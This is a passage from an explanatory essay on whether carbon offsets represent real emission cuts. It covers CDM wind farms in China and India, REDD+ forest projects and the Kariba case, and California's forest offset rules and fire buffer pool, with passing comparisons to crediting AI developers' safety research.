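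This is good evidence that the additionality test failed to pick out the weaker projects, but it can't show which individual farms needed credits. Huenteler and Chan define every uncredited farm as one that needed no help, but some developers may have started building in the hope of credits they never received. The same caution applies to uncredited farms in India.

China also kept building wind farms at much the same pace after 2012, when new projects could no longer sell credits into the EU's trading system. This would be weak evidence on its own, because the Chinese government supported wind power in other ways and an established industry may need less help than a new one. But it is consistent with the comparison of returns.

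Credited farms did have some attractive features. On average, they had larger turbines than uncredited farms and used foreign technology more often, especially in the CDM's early years. They were also slightly further from existing wind farms, at 17 kilometres compared with 15 for uncredited farms, which suggests that their developers were a little more willing to try new areas. These differences were small, and most had faded by 2012. However, uncredited developers were the first to use Chinese-designed turbines on a significant scale.

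Supporters of the CDM count technology transfer and finance for clean energy in poorer countries among its achievements, as does Dialogue Earth's *Lessons from controversy (2)*. But if a developer would have built the same farm with the same imported turbines anyway, the CDM did not cause the transfer. The developers who were best at obtaining credits may simply have been the ones who could afford better equipment. Credits may also have paid for better turbines on farms that would have been built regardless. In that case, the CDM should have issued credits only for the extra power from the better turbines, but it issued them for the farm's whole output.

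### Why credits seldom decided whether to build

Probst and colleagues attribute the low additionality of wind power mainly to its finances. A wind farm costs a lot to build, and banks want it to have a secure income before they lend. Chan calculated that credits would provide only 13 percent of the Chinese farms' revenue up to 2035, even if the farms earned every credit they expected and sold them all at the price they had assumed.

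A small share of revenue can still affect profits a lot. Most of a farm's electricity income goes towards recovering construction costs, while earning credits adds little cost. In the example above, credits make up about a tenth of revenue but raise the return by nearly two percentage points. Chan reports that typical Chinese projects expected credits to raise their return by 4.7 points, which could easily turn a bad investment into a good one.

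The argument about revenue is therefore convincing only because the income from credits was also unreliable. Chinese farms had fixed electricity prices, but the price of credits could change sharply, and developers could not be sure of receiving any credits. At their peak, the farms were supposed to earn $1.94 billion a year from credits, but they earned between $1.13 billion and $1.87 billion over the whole period from 2003 to 2015. Developers could not have foreseen how large the shortfall would be, but they had good reason not to build a farm that depended on that money.

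Some evidence indicates that investors cared about credits. Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2010), in *Wind farm investment risks under uncertain CDM benefit in China*, argued that uncertainty about CDM benefits was keeping foreign investors out of Chinese wind power. This suggests that more dependable credits could have influenced some decisions, but it doesn't show that credits influenced the farms that developers did build.

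Even reliable credits change the decision only for farms near the borderline. Suppose credits add two points to a farm's return and developers insist on at least 8 percent. A farm that would return 9 percent without credits gets built anyway, and one that would return 5 percent still isn't worth building with them. Only farms that would return between 6 and 8 percent without credits are additional. To identify them, a regulator has to estimate returns to well within two points, and in the example above an error of 0.8 points was enough to reverse the verdict. A regulator would have the same difficulty with AI safety research that also helps a developer sell its products.

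The 2016 analysis for the European Commission, led by Martin Cames, applied similar reasoning to the CDM as a whole. The team examined the CDM's rules and judged whole types of project, partly by how much credits could change their finances, rather than auditing every project again. On that basis, it doubted 85 percent of the projects it covered. The method doesn't separate good wind farms from bad ones, but it doesn't depend on developers' private forecasts. Some standards later excluded most large renewable projects, although VoxDev, which publishes research on development economics, notes that the Paris Agreement and newer Chinese and Indian schemes still allow offsets under rules similar to the CDM's.

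The best defence of the CDM's wind projects is that they may have helped the whole industry, for instance by training engineers, building up suppliers and making banks more comfortable with wind power. Huenteler and Chan accept that this effect could be large but say they cannot estimate it. Calel and colleagues calculated that, to make up for the credits given to Indian wind farms that would clearly have been built anyway, every other credit would have had to cut emissions by 2.12 tonnes instead of one. That is equivalent to the remaining CDM farms causing half of India's uncredited wind capacity to be built. Only farms that needed credits can count towards this effect, because the others would have trained the same engineers without them.

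## Tropical forest projects credited against inflated deforestation forecasts

Unlike wind farms, projects that protect forests have no electricity to sell, so they can often make a better case that they need income from credits. Their weak point is the baseline, which is an estimate of how much forest would have disappeared without the project. Until recently, the developer usually made this estimate and earned more credits if it was high.

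These projects are called REDD+, short for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation. Governments run REDD+ programmes for whole countries or regions, but most of the controversy is about stand-alone projects that sell credits to companies. Credits for avoiding deforestation make up nearly a quarter of the voluntary carbon market, according to *Demystifying voluntary carbon credits* (West et al., 2025). Independent researchers have mostly studied projects certified by Verra, the largest standard setter.

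### How a developer forecast the loss of a forest

Imagine a project that protects 100,000 hectares. The developer chose a *reference area*, a piece of unprotected land that was supposed to face the same pressures as the project forest, and used satellite images to measure how quickly people had cleared it in the past. The developer then projected this clearing into the future, using a historical average, a trend line or a more elaborate model, and applied the result to the project forest. Credits depended on the difference between this forecast and what the project forest actually lost:

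credits = (forecast loss − observed loss) × tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare

Suppose the forest is forecast to lose 1.2 percent of its area, or 1,200 hectares, a year, but it loses 200. The developer claims to have saved 1,000 hectares a year. If each hectare holds carbon equivalent to 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the project earns 400,000 credits a year.

Anyone with satellite images can check the 200 hectares, but the 1,200 is much harder to check, and it typically stayed the same for ten years whatever happened to the local economy. Verra's rules also gave developers a lot of freedom in choosing the reference area. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes four methods that the early projects could use. Two required the reference area's exposure to the causes of deforestation to be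 within 10 percent of the range found in the project forest. Another allowed 20 percent, and the fourth, VM0009, set no limit.

### Comparing the project with real forest

Researchers can later test a forecast against forest loss on similar, unprotected land. No single piece of land will match the project area perfectly, so they often combine several into a *synthetic control*. They weight the pieces so that their average rate of forest loss before the project began matches the project area's. If the match is good, the weighted average for later years estimates how much forest the project area would have lost without protection.

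Here is a simple version with two plots, showing how much forest each lost per year:

| | Before the project | After the project began |
|---|---|---|
| Plot A (weight two-thirds) | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Plot B (weight one-third) | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Synthetic control | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Project forest | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The project saved 200 hectares of forest a year, or 0.2 percent of its 100,000 hectares. The developer claimed 1,000 hectares a year and received 400,000 credits annually, when it should have received 80,000.

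This method has the advantage of picking up changes nobody foresaw. If the price of beef rises and farmers clear more land everywhere, the plots in the synthetic control lose more forest too. A forecast from old satellite images can't reflect that increase in clearing.

Brazil's government began to act against deforestation in 2004, and forest loss fell substantially until 2012. Developers had based their forecasts on the high rates before 2004, so they probably received credits for a fall that the government had caused. Thales West and his co-authors raised this problem in *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon* (2020). They built synthetic controls from other rural landholdings and found that the baselines had considerably overstated the projects' effect.

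### Little sign of avoided deforestation in six countries

In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) next studied projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia, Tanzania, Zambia and the Democratic Republic of Congo. None of these countries had seen a national fall in deforestation like Brazil's, so a change in national policy can't explain the results. For each project site, the team looked for control plots with similar terrain, distances to towns and rates of nearby clearing. It checked whether the synthetic control could reproduce forest loss in the years just before the project started, and left out sites where the match was poor.

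Only eight of the 26 sites showed any evidence of reduced deforestation, and those eight reduced it by less than their developers had claimed, according to Inside Climate News' *Carbon Offsets to Reduce Deforestation Are Significantly Overestimating Their Impact*. Developers of the 18 projects with enough information to compare credits had expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020. The team estimated that 5.4 million of these, or 6.1 percent, represented real reductions. By November 2021, buyers had used at least 14.6 million credits from the same projects to offset emissions, nearly three times the team's estimate of real reductions.

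The team suggested three reasons for the gap. Developers may have honestly expected alarming trends to continue, the ten-year baselines could not be adjusted when conditions changed, and some developers may have inflated their forecasts to sell more credits. The comparison with control plots can't separate these explanations.

In 2022, Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues reported a result that sounds much more favorable. They matched small squares of forest inside REDD+ projects with similar squares outside. The squares inside lost 0.2 percent of their forest a year, compared with 0.4 percent for those outside. On average, then, the projects had halved deforestation.

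The two findings conflict less than they seem to. West and colleagues estimated similar average reductions for the projects in Peru and in Africa, about 0.2 percent a year. They had only a few sites in each region, so they couldn't rule out that the African result was due to chance, whereas Guizar-Coutiño's team had many squares. Most of the sites West and colleagues studied showed no significant reduction, but some of these may have had a modest effect. Even if every estimated reduction was real, it was much too small to justify the credits. In an early version of their paper, the Peruvian projects saved an average of 686 hectares a year, while the baselines assumed a loss of 3,661 without the projects.

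### The investigation of January 2023

The dispute reached the public through a nine-month investigation by the *Guardian*, the German newspaper *Die Zeit* and the investigative journalism group SourceMaterial. They reported that 94 percent of the credits had no benefit to the climate (Lang, 2023, *REDD carbon offsets don't address the climate crisis*). The journalists compared developers' claims with the results of academic studies, including an early version of the six-country paper that was not yet peer-reviewed. In that version, the researchers judged that 5.5 million of the 89 million expected credits were real, which implies that about 94 percent were not.

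Basing such a damaging claim partly on an unreviewed paper was risky, but peer review changed little. The number of sites with some evidence of reduced deforestation rose from six to eight, and the number of real credits fell from 5.5 million to 5.4 million. The bigger problem is how people have used the 94 percent figure, which describes credits from the projects that researchers had managed to study. It is easy to misread as a finding about all of Verra's forest credits or as a claim that 94 percent of projects did nothing.

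In the Madre de Dios region of Peru, a company called Bosques Amazónicos paid Brazil nut farmers to conserve their forest. The campaign group Foodwatch found in 2021 that the company had overestimated by a factor of eight how much deforestation it was preventing, according to SourceMaterial's *The Carbon Con*. The company later admitted that some of the farmers had cleared forest it was paying them to protect.

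According to a London School of Economics blog post (LSE, 2023), Verra collected 10 cents for every credit it certified, which gave it a financial reason to overlook such problems. Buyers became much more cautious after the investigation. Lang cites a Barclays estimate that the price of a credit fell from about $9 at the start of 2022 to about $2 by August 2023, although some of that fall may have come before the articles.

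### Were the control areas really comparable?

Verra strongly disagreed with the research and gave its reasons in *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023). It first objected that the team had analysed only 24, by its count, of the 93 REDD+ projects it had registered. This is a good reason not to apply the 6.1 percent figure to every project, but it doesn't change the result for the projects in the sample.

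Verra's more serious objection was about the control plots. The team had scattered 1,000 circles at random across each country and used between one and nine of them for each project. Some were hundreds of kilometres from the project, and projects on Colombia's Pacific coast had controls in the Amazon and the Andes. The team had matched plots on factors such as slope, elevation and distance to towns, but not on forest type, farming practices or access to markets, which Verra considered the key local causes of deforestation.

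Suppose a company is about to open a palm oil mill beside the project forest. Plots in another region may have the same slopes and the same distance to the nearest town, but no planned mill. A synthetic control built from those plots would lose little forest, so a project that had kept palm growers out of the forest would look as if it had achieved nothing. Statisticians call the mill an *unobserved confounder*, a factor the researchers haven't measured that differs between the project and its controls and affects the outcome.

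Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues tested this objection in a later study, which the University of Oxford's *Unobserved confounders cannot explain the discrepancy between claimed and actual carbon offsets* summarises. They couldn't measure every local cause of deforestation, so they calculated how strong an unmeasured one would have to be to explain the difference between their estimates and the developers' claims. They compared this with the effect of accessibility, or how easily people can reach the forest, which is one of the strongest known causes of deforestation. For many projects, the unmeasured cause would have to be implausibly strong. According to Swinfield and colleagues, its effect would have to be several times as large as that of the most influential factor the researchers had measured.

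That is a convincing answer to the claim that local conditions account for the apparent over-crediting in general. It doesn't rule out that explanation for every project, because the result held for many but not all of them, and the same study found that some should have received more credits than they did.

Verra also argued that the developers' reference areas should be better comparisons because they were nearby and chosen with local knowledge. Swinfield and colleagues found the opposite for Verra project 958, in Peru. The adjacent reference area took an average of 13.8 hours to reach, compared with 25.5 hours for the project forest. At the start of the period the developer used, forest covered 78 percent of the reference area and 95 percent of the project area. The researchers' own control plots were spread across Peru, but were nearly identical to the project on everything the researchers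 measured. Land near a project may differ from it because developers tend to put projects in remote forest, and the land next to remote forest is usually easier to reach.

Verra also argued, more convincingly, that controls chosen for a similar history of clearing may be places that nobody threatens. Its rules require a project area to be fully forested at the start, so past clearing there will be close to zero even if loggers are about to arrive. West and colleagues tried to allow for this by matching on clearing within 10 kilometres of the project, where a threat should show up first. They also compared projects with places that became projects later, which developers had presumably chosen for similar reasons, and again found no significant reduction in deforestation. Verra replied that such checks only reshuffled the same data. The checks reduce the concern, but they could still miss a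 threat that appeared suddenly.

Verra pointed out that in 2011 the University of Maryland had improved its satellite map of forest loss, which made earlier and later years hard to compare. West told Inside Climate News that this was useful criticism and that his team had removed the control areas the change might have affected. The conclusions stayed the same. Others in the industry argued that global maps miss deforestation that developers' own maps detect. Swinfield and colleagues checked this for 36 project areas using a European Union map of tropical forest. They found a median loss of 0.26 percent a year, higher than the 0.17 percent the developers had reported. They couldn't repeat the check in the reference areas because project documents didn't report deforestation rates there.

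### Larger samples and the source of the excess

Two later studies addressed Verra's complaint about sample size. In October 2025, Tang and colleagues published an analysis of 52 projects in 14 countries, some with several sites, in *Science*. iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre where one of the researchers works, reports that only 19 percent of the projects met their stated targets for cutting emissions. In Colombia, most developers had claimed a deforestation risk more than ten times the team's estimate. But some Brazilian projects had achieved large reductions.

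In April 2026, Swinfield and colleagues published a synthesis of six evaluations, including those by West, Guizar-Coutiño and Tang. It covered 44 projects, or 45 percent of those that were producing credits by 2020. Developers had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the independent estimates supported. Several of the team had worked on the earlier evaluations, so the synthesis is not an independent check on them. It is useful mainly because it brings together estimates that different groups had made with different maps and methods.

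| Study | Sites or projects with less deforestation than their controls | Share of credits with support |
|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues (2023) | 8 of 26 sites | 6.1% |
| Tang and colleagues (2025) | 21 of 66 sites (statistically significant) | 13.2% |
| Swinfield and colleagues (2026) | 36 of 44 projects (12 statistically significant) | About 9% (1 in 10.7) |

Swinfield's team also tried to find out where the excess came from. For 17 projects, it had a map of the reference area as well as the other data it needed. It started from the independent estimate of how much forest the projects had saved, and replaced its own inputs with the developers' inputs one at a time:

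| Calculation | Forest saved per year (median) |
|---|---|
| Independent estimate | 0.18% |
| With developers' figures for loss inside the project | 0.20% |
| With developers' reference areas as well | 0.64% |
| With an allowance for developers' maps, which detected less loss | 0.35% |
| Developers' certified claims, based on forecasts | 0.95% |

The overall gap is 0.77 percentage points. Using the developers' reference areas added 0.44 points, because those areas were easier to reach and had already lost more forest. The allowance for maps subtracted 0.29 points. That left 0.60 points, or 78 percent of the gap, which the team attributed to the developers' forecasting models. This figure is quite uncertain because the sample was small, most of the individual steps were not statistically significant, and the team assigned to forecasting whatever the other steps did not account for.

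Even so, better reference areas alone would probably not have prevented inflated forecasts. Developers could also choose among several approved methods and models, and earlier research showed that they tended to pick ones that gave higher estimates. Swinfield's team found that, for four projects, one of Verra's other methods would have produced a figure close to the independent estimate. Verra's newer method, VM0048, no longer lets developers choose the reference area, but it still relies on a forecast.

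Swinfield and colleagues propose that Verra and other standard setters instead issue credits only after comparing each project with real control areas. West and colleagues acknowledge that someone could damage the control areas to make a project look good, and that a long-lived project might outlast any suitable ones. The method also requires enough control areas. A researcher can choose from thousands of patches of tropical forest, but anyone estimating how much safety research an AI developer would have done without credits would have only a few similar companies to compare it with.

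### Why the estimates differ

These studies differ partly because they count different credits. West and colleagues compared real reductions with the credits that developers expected to generate, while Tang's team used credits that Verra had issued. Tang's team judged that about 35 million credits were real. That is 15 percent of the 228 million that the 48 projects with public data had received, so the team's 13.2 percent figure must refer to a slightly different total.

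Estimates of overclaiming also depend on how researchers take the average. Suppose four small projects each claim to save 200 hectares but save 50, while a large one claims 10,000 and saves 500. The small projects overclaim by a factor of 4 and the large one by a factor of 20, so the average across projects is 7.2. Together, though, the five projects claim 10,800 hectares and save 700, which is overclaiming by a factor of 15.4. The project average is more useful for learning how developers typically behave, but the combined figure is a better guide to the harm done by the credits.

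Swinfield and colleagues found the same pattern. Projects were over-credited by an average factor of 4.1, but the factor for all credits together was 10.7 because a few very large projects had made the most exaggerated claims. Without the nine biggest issuers, the overall factor fell to about 4.0, which is consistent with the 24.7 percent achievement ratio that Probst and colleagues calculated for avoided deforestation.

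Much of the rest comes from the choice of countries and the treatment of uncertain results. West's six-country study left out Brazil, where Tang's team found some of the best projects, and Madagascar, where two projects in the synthesis had saved more forest than they claimed. Counting only statistically significant reductions also gives fewer successful projects than counting every project with less deforestation than its controls. This is why 36 of the 44 projects in the synthesis appear to have worked, but the evidence is strong for only 12 of them individually.

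The overall factor of 10.7 has a wide 95 percent confidence interval, from 5.4 to 26.5. Even at 5.4, more than four out of five credits would not correspond to a real reduction.

### Good projects that sell bad credits

The hypothetical project described earlier saved 200 of the 400 hectares of forest that would otherwise have been lost each year. It halved deforestation, as the average project did in Guizar-Coutiño's 2022 study, and many conservationists would be delighted with that. But its developer claimed to have saved 1,000 hectares a year, so four-fifths of its credits represented no saved forest.

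The project's success depends on what the buyers do. If they treat the payment as a donation, the result is 200 more hectares of forest every year. If they use all 400,000 credits to justify emissions that they would otherwise have cut, the project prevents 80,000 tonnes of emissions but its credits allow 400,000. Emissions are then 320,000 tonnes a year higher than they would have been without the project, even though it does protect forest.

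Julia Jones, a conservation scientist who worked on the synthesis, makes this distinction in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests*. She worries that the scandal has made people suspicious of any use of carbon finance for forests. The researchers want projects to sell far fewer credits at a higher price. In the example, the project would have to charge five times as much per credit to earn the same income. Some buyers would refuse to pay that, but they would know what it costs to save a tonne.

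This defence has limits. Eight projects in the synthesis lost more forest than their controls, although the difference was statistically significant for only one. Some developers may have had little money to carry out their plans, since they could sell credits only after certification. Better baselines also wouldn't solve every problem with these projects. Arun Agrawal, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, told Inside Climate News that the whole approach was misguided, partly because most projects don't give Indigenous communities enough ownership of forests they have rights to.

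### The Kariba project

The best-known case of a bad forecast is the Kariba project, near Lake Kariba in northern Zimbabwe. It began in 2011 and covered more than 750,000 hectares, nearly the size of Puerto Rico. Carbon Green Investments owned the project. South Pole, a carbon consultancy, did the technical work and sold the credits, usually for a 25 percent commission.

South Pole used VM0009, the Verra method with no set limit on how much a reference area could differ from the project. The method assumes that deforestation follows an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, speeds up as people move in and levels off when little forest is left. A standard formula for such a curve is

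F = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

where F is the share of the forest that people have cleared by year t, a sets the starting point and b sets the speed. Suppose 10 percent has gone when the project begins. If b is 0.05, people will clear another 5.5 percent of the original forest over the next ten years. If b is 0.15, they will clear another 23 percent. Tripling the speed quadruples the forecast loss, and satellite images from the early part of the curve may not show clearly which speed is right.

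According to South Pole's *Kariba forest carbon project*, an account by one of its founders, Zimbabwe's economic collapse drove unemployed farm workers back to their home areas, and deforestation surged across the countryside. A model based on those years could easily project the crisis rate of deforestation forward as if it were a lasting trend.

The model forecast 6.6 million credits a year, but the project earned about 3.6 million. South Pole says the number fell because the trees and soil held less carbon than it had assumed. The forecast of how much forest would disappear did not change, yet South Pole presents the lower number as evidence that credits depended on measurement and not on the forecast.

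VM0009 included a correction that required the developer, after ten years, to compare the forecast with actual deforestation in the reference area. If the project had received too many credits, it would receive fewer in later years until it had made up the difference. South Pole's *The real facts on Kariba REDD+* (2023), published that January in response to critical press coverage, defended the credits as legitimate, but the company already suspected that the forecast had been too high. It stopped immediate sales of the credits for 2019 to 2021.

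Verra suspended the Kariba project in October 2023, after an article in the *New Yorker* made serious allegations about how its owner had run it. In 2024, with the review still under way, Carbon Green Investments withdrew the project from Verra's registry. In September 2025, Verra announced that its carbon accounting review had found much less deforestation in the reference area than forecast, and that 15.2 million of the 26.8 million credits it had issued (57 percent) were excess. Five rounds of checks by auditors had not prevented this, according to NewsDay's *Kariba carbon credits dispute escalates*.

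The true excess may be larger, because Verra replaced the forecast with real deforestation but kept the developer's reference area. If people could reach that area more easily than the project forest, as in the 17 projects that Swinfield's team mapped, the corrected baseline would still be too high. Verra's figures imply that Kariba received about 2.3 times as many credits as it should have. Transparency International's *South Pole under fire for faulty credits claims* reports that one ratings firm put the factor at five to eight, and that the chief scientist of another suggested it could be as high as 30.

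Buyers had already used 10.3 million of the excess credits, and Verra decided that those would remain valid. It invited the owners of the other 4.9 million to cancel them, and South Pole gave up 2.5 million. Verra also asked Carbon Green Investments to buy and cancel credits from other projects to make up for the excess. According to Badgley, Allen and Chay (2025), in *Verra doesn’t have a good solution for excess crediting*, replacing just the used credits would cost about $37 million, even at the price of the lowest-rated REDD+ credits. Verra itself had less than $24 million in net assets. (Verra cancelled another 15 million credits that the project had never sold or had paid into an insurance pool against fire and other losses, but this did nothing to replace the ones that buyers had used.)

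South Pole maintains that it applied the method correctly. Its *Response to Verra’s final update on its Section 6 review* (2026) argues that the built-in correction would have worked if Verra had not allowed the project to leave. That may be right, but the correction depended on the developer staying in the scheme. A developer that has sold too many credits can leave and keep the money instead of working for years without new income. Badgley and colleagues argue that this gives other developers an incentive to do what Kariba's owner did.

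Verra's final review, published in June 2026, covered the allegations about trophy hunting, finances and payments to local communities. The auditors rechecked their original work and found no evidence that the project had broken the rules. But Verra acknowledged that the withdrawal had prevented them from gathering new evidence, so they could only reassess what they had seen years before the allegations.

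Verra could have avoided the debt by checking the reference area before it issued each batch of credits. Swinfield and colleagues point out that this need not delay payment, because developers already have to wait for the project forest to be measured. But Kariba would have had fewer than half as many credits to sell, and South Pole says the project could barely cover its running costs for most of the 2010s even with the credits it had.

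## California forests: credit for being above average, and insurance against fire

Developers of tropical forest projects could earn more credits by forecasting heavier deforestation. California gave forest owners less freedom to set their baselines. Its regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), uses the average forest in each region to set a minimum baseline. Owners can't claim that they would otherwise have cut down all their trees, but those with above-average forests can earn credits for leaving them alone.

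Companies in the linked cap-and-trade markets of California and Quebec used almost 159 million offsets between 2013 and 2020, according to *Carbon Offsets* (Cullenward and Burtraw, 2022). Forests supply about 80 percent of all credits. Landowners across the continental United States and in parts of coastal Alaska can enroll their forests. Most forest credits come from "improved forest management", in which an owner stores more carbon in an existing forest, for instance by waiting longer between harvests.

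### How an unchanged forest earns credits

CARB divides the country into regions and each region into broad forest types. It then uses federal survey data to calculate the average carbon per acre for each type, which it calls "common practice". An owner who wants credits measures the carbon in her own trees and submits a baseline scenario for the next 100 years without credits. As Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, explain, the scenario has to be legal and financially feasible, but it doesn't have to describe what she intends to do. Leaving out some smaller adjustments, she receives this many credits at the start:

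upfront credits = (measured carbon per acre − baseline average per acre) × acres

A project's average baseline can't be lower than common practice, and the owner earns the most when the two are equal. In 89 percent of the projects that Badgley and colleagues analysed, the baseline was within 5 percent of common practice. The developer of one project described in its paperwork how it used mathematical optimisation to get as close as possible. Upfront credits for carbon above the baseline made up about 63 percent of all the offset credits that CARB had issued by September 2020.

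The Southern Cascades region, which runs from the Pacific coast to the foothills of the Sierra Nevada, combines a wet western area with two drier ones. Common practice for mixed conifers across the region is 121.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre. Here is what a typical 10,000-acre conifer forest would earn in each area:

| Area | Local average (tonnes per acre) | Upfront credits |
|---|---|---|
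| Wet west | 150.5 | 287,000 |
| First drier area | 120.6 | None |
| Second drier area | 100.6 | None |

Suppose the owner in the west has no plans to log. She submits a scenario in which she logs down to 121.8 tonnes, and receives 287,000 credits, worth about $3.9 million at the late-2020 price of $13.67 per credit. In exchange, she has to keep the carbon in place for a century. But her harvests don't change, and her forest holds more carbon than common practice only because it gets more rain.

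### Thirty million excess credits

The pattern in the Southern Cascades example is real. CARB had said that merging neighbouring areas would not change common practice by more than 10 percent, but this merger lowered it by 19 percent for the western forests. Projects in the region cluster in the wet west.

Badgley and colleagues recalculated common practice for each project using only survey plots with a similar mix of tree species, then used CARB's own formula to count how many credits the project would have earned. Because they changed only this average, they did not have to guess whether any owner would have logged. Across 65 projects with 102.1 million upfront credits, they found an excess of 30.0 million, or 29.4 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 20.1 to 37.8 percent.

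The worst case was in the mountains of New Mexico. The rules allowed a project in a forest of mostly Douglas fir and ponderosa pine to register as pinyon and juniper woodland, for which CARB's common practice baseline was zero. The project earned 4.4 million upfront credits. It should have earned none, because the forest held less carbon than the average for similar forests.

By the same method, a few projects on the northern California coast received too few credits. Badgley and colleagues suspect that this result is partly due to their own classification, which does not account for how those forests will change as they grow. The Environmental Defense Fund's *New Research Shows Opportunity to Improve California Forest Carbon Market* reports that a later study also found that carbon storage had been overestimated in one ecologically diverse region.

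The 29.4 percent includes only the error from inaccurate averages. The other 70 percent of credits may still have gone to owners who would never have logged their forests down to the baseline.

### Did enrolled owners log less?

*Forest offsets partner climate-change mitigation with conservation*, by Anderson, Field and Mach, was an early attempt to test additionality. According to REDD-Monitor (2017), a blog that criticises forest offsets, they found that most projects had active logging at the start, and took this as a sign that credits were changing how owners managed their land.

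In *Using remote sensing to quantify the additional climate benefits*, Coffield, Vo and colleagues (2022) used satellite data to compare all 37 projects in California with nearby private forest. Sierra Pacific Industries, a large timber company, had logged its active and proposed project lands 27 percent more than its other Californian land between 1986 and 2012. Coffield and colleagues took this as a sign that the company was earning credits while it waited for cut forest to grow back. Another company, Green Diamond, had logged its project land less than its other land. The project land had a lot of tanoak, which has little timber value, and only 4 percent redwood, compared with 25 percent on the company's other land.

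Both explanations are plausible, so past logging is weak evidence. A sceptic can take heavy logging as a sign that the forest is recovering, and light logging as a sign that the owner isn't interested in the timber. A better test is whether owners changed how they managed their forests after they joined.

Coffield and colleagues could run that test on the 16 projects that had started by 2014. Carbon accumulation slowed at 12 of them and rose by a statistically insignificant amount at the other four. Harvest rates did not fall on most project land. But the carbon data ended in 2017, so some projects had only three years of results. Owners who thin their trees to reduce fire risk may also store less carbon at first.

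Researchers later extended the comparison to 90 credited projects in 24 states, using satellite images from 1985 to 2020. They matched points inside projects with points outside that had similar slopes and similar distances to roads and sawmills, then checked whether logging fell more inside once a project started. They found no statistically significant effect after three years or five. Logging and other management disturbed 0.16 percent of the projects' land a year, compared with 0.22 percent in the surrounding regions, but that difference existed before the projects began.

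Logging fell only on land owned by timber investment managers and real estate investment trusts, which received about 24 percent of the credits in the sample. Their forests exceeded common practice by about 15 percent on average, the smallest margin of any group, compared with 45 percent for family-owned forests. A large margin earns more credits per acre, but it did not indicate that the owner would change anything. On land owned mainly by conservation groups and land trusts, logging rose after enrolment, possibly because some owners were thinning for the long-term health of the forest.

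CARB responded by pointing to potential biases in the study (Pinto 2023, *Academics once again find California forest offset protocol lacks additionality*). One possible bias is that owners enrolled forests just as the trees became ready to cut. Logging would then have risen without credits, and keeping it level would be a real achievement. The researchers could not rule this out but thought it unlikely. Most economic models suggest that an owner needs more than $50 a tonne to delay a profitable harvest, but credits had sold for less than $20.

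A stronger defence is that five years is a short part of a 100-year commitment. Without credits, an owner might have waited until year 20 to log, but some baselines assume much earlier logging. In one example from Badgley and colleagues, carbon falls from about 170 tonnes an acre to about 100 within 25 years. If many enrolled owners had planned to log at that pace, a difference should have started to show within five years.

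Probst and colleagues base their figure of zero for American forest management on 106 projects, which is the sum of the 16 and the 90. That figure therefore seems to describe the first few years of very long projects. It is good evidence that owners did not change much at the start, when they received most of their credits, but it can't show what they will do in 2060.

### Why standard rules attracted the wrong forests

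Regulators adopted standard rules because judging projects case by case had worked badly. Under the CDM, each wind farm developer could argue its own case with its own forecasts, and officials had little chance of proving it wrong. A standard rule replaces that argument with a number from a table, which is cheaper to apply and leaves developers less room to make things up.

However, a standard rule is open to adverse selection, because owners still decide whether to join. For example, suppose two forests in the wet west each hold 180 tonnes an acre. One belongs to a timber company that is about to log it down to 120, and the other to a land trust that would never log it. Both owners would receive the same credits for joining, but only the trust joins, because the company would have to give up a harvest worth more than the credits.

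Even if CARB had used the correct local average of 150.5 tonnes, the trust would have earned 29.5 credits an acre. A scheme that credited AI developers for employing more safety researchers than the industry average would have the same problem, because the companies with the largest safety teams could earn credits without hiring anyone.

Badgley and colleagues suggest that regulators could also issue fewer credits per tonne to allow for expected adverse selection, limit which forests can join, and check results before tens of millions of credits are affected. A discount would bring the number of credits closer to the carbon actually saved, but it would also lower the timber company's payment, which was already too low. The land trust would accept the discount and stay. Mulkern (2025) reported in *California should end its emissions offset program, researchers say* that two professors at the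 University of California, Berkeley, had instead called for the state to end the programme.

### Could an auction pick better participants?

Karl Aspelund and Anna Russo studied adverse selection in the Conservation Reserve Program, through which the US government pays farmers to stop growing crops on environmentally sensitive land. Globus-Harris and Karney cite this study as part of a small but growing literature that measures additionality with real data.

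Farmers bid for these payments in an auction. The government scores each bid on its environmental benefits and its price, and accepts those that score above a cut-off. A farmer who just missed the cut-off should be much like one who just passed it, so the losers show what the winners would have done without the money. Aspelund and Russo used satellite data to compare how the two groups used their land. About three in four winners near the cut-off would have kept their land out of crops anyway.

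Competition on price doesn't remove farmers who never meant to plant, and can favour them because they can afford to bid low. Aspelund and Russo therefore designed scoring rules that also use a farmer's bid and land to predict how much a payment would change. Suppose one farmer asks for $50 an acre but has only a 20 percent chance of planting without the payment, while another asks for $100 an acre and has an 80 percent chance. The higher bid is better value, because it costs $125 for each acre it is expected to take out of crops, compared with $250 for the lower bid.

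In their model, auctions of this kind perform better than the existing one, but the predictions are only reliable on average and can't reveal any one farmer's plans. They also depend on records of what many similar farmers did with their land after losing an auction. California has no such auction, since any owner who meets its rules can earn credits.

### A reserve against fire

California law also requires offsets to be permanent but doesn't define the word, and CARB has interpreted it as at least 100 years. Private standards typically require 20 to 40 years. Even a century is short compared with how long carbon dioxide from fossil fuels stays in the air.

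To back up the 100-year promise, CARB runs a *buffer pool*, a shared reserve of credits that nobody can sell. Each project contributes between 8.7 and 19.2 percent of its credits. For each tonne of stored carbon that a fire releases, CARB cancels one credit from the pool, up to the total that the project earned, and the buyer's credit stays valid. The pool works like an insurance fund, so contributions must be large enough to cover losses.

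In *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized* (2022), CarbonPlan's Grayson Badgley, Danny Cullenward and colleagues checked whether the buffer pool was large enough. By January 2022, projects had contributed 31.0 million credits to insure another 200.5 million. About 6 million of those contributed were for wildfire. The team estimated that in less than ten years, fires at six projects had destroyed carbon equivalent to between 5.7 and 6.8 million credits, or 95 to 114 percent of the amount that was supposed to cover fire for a century.

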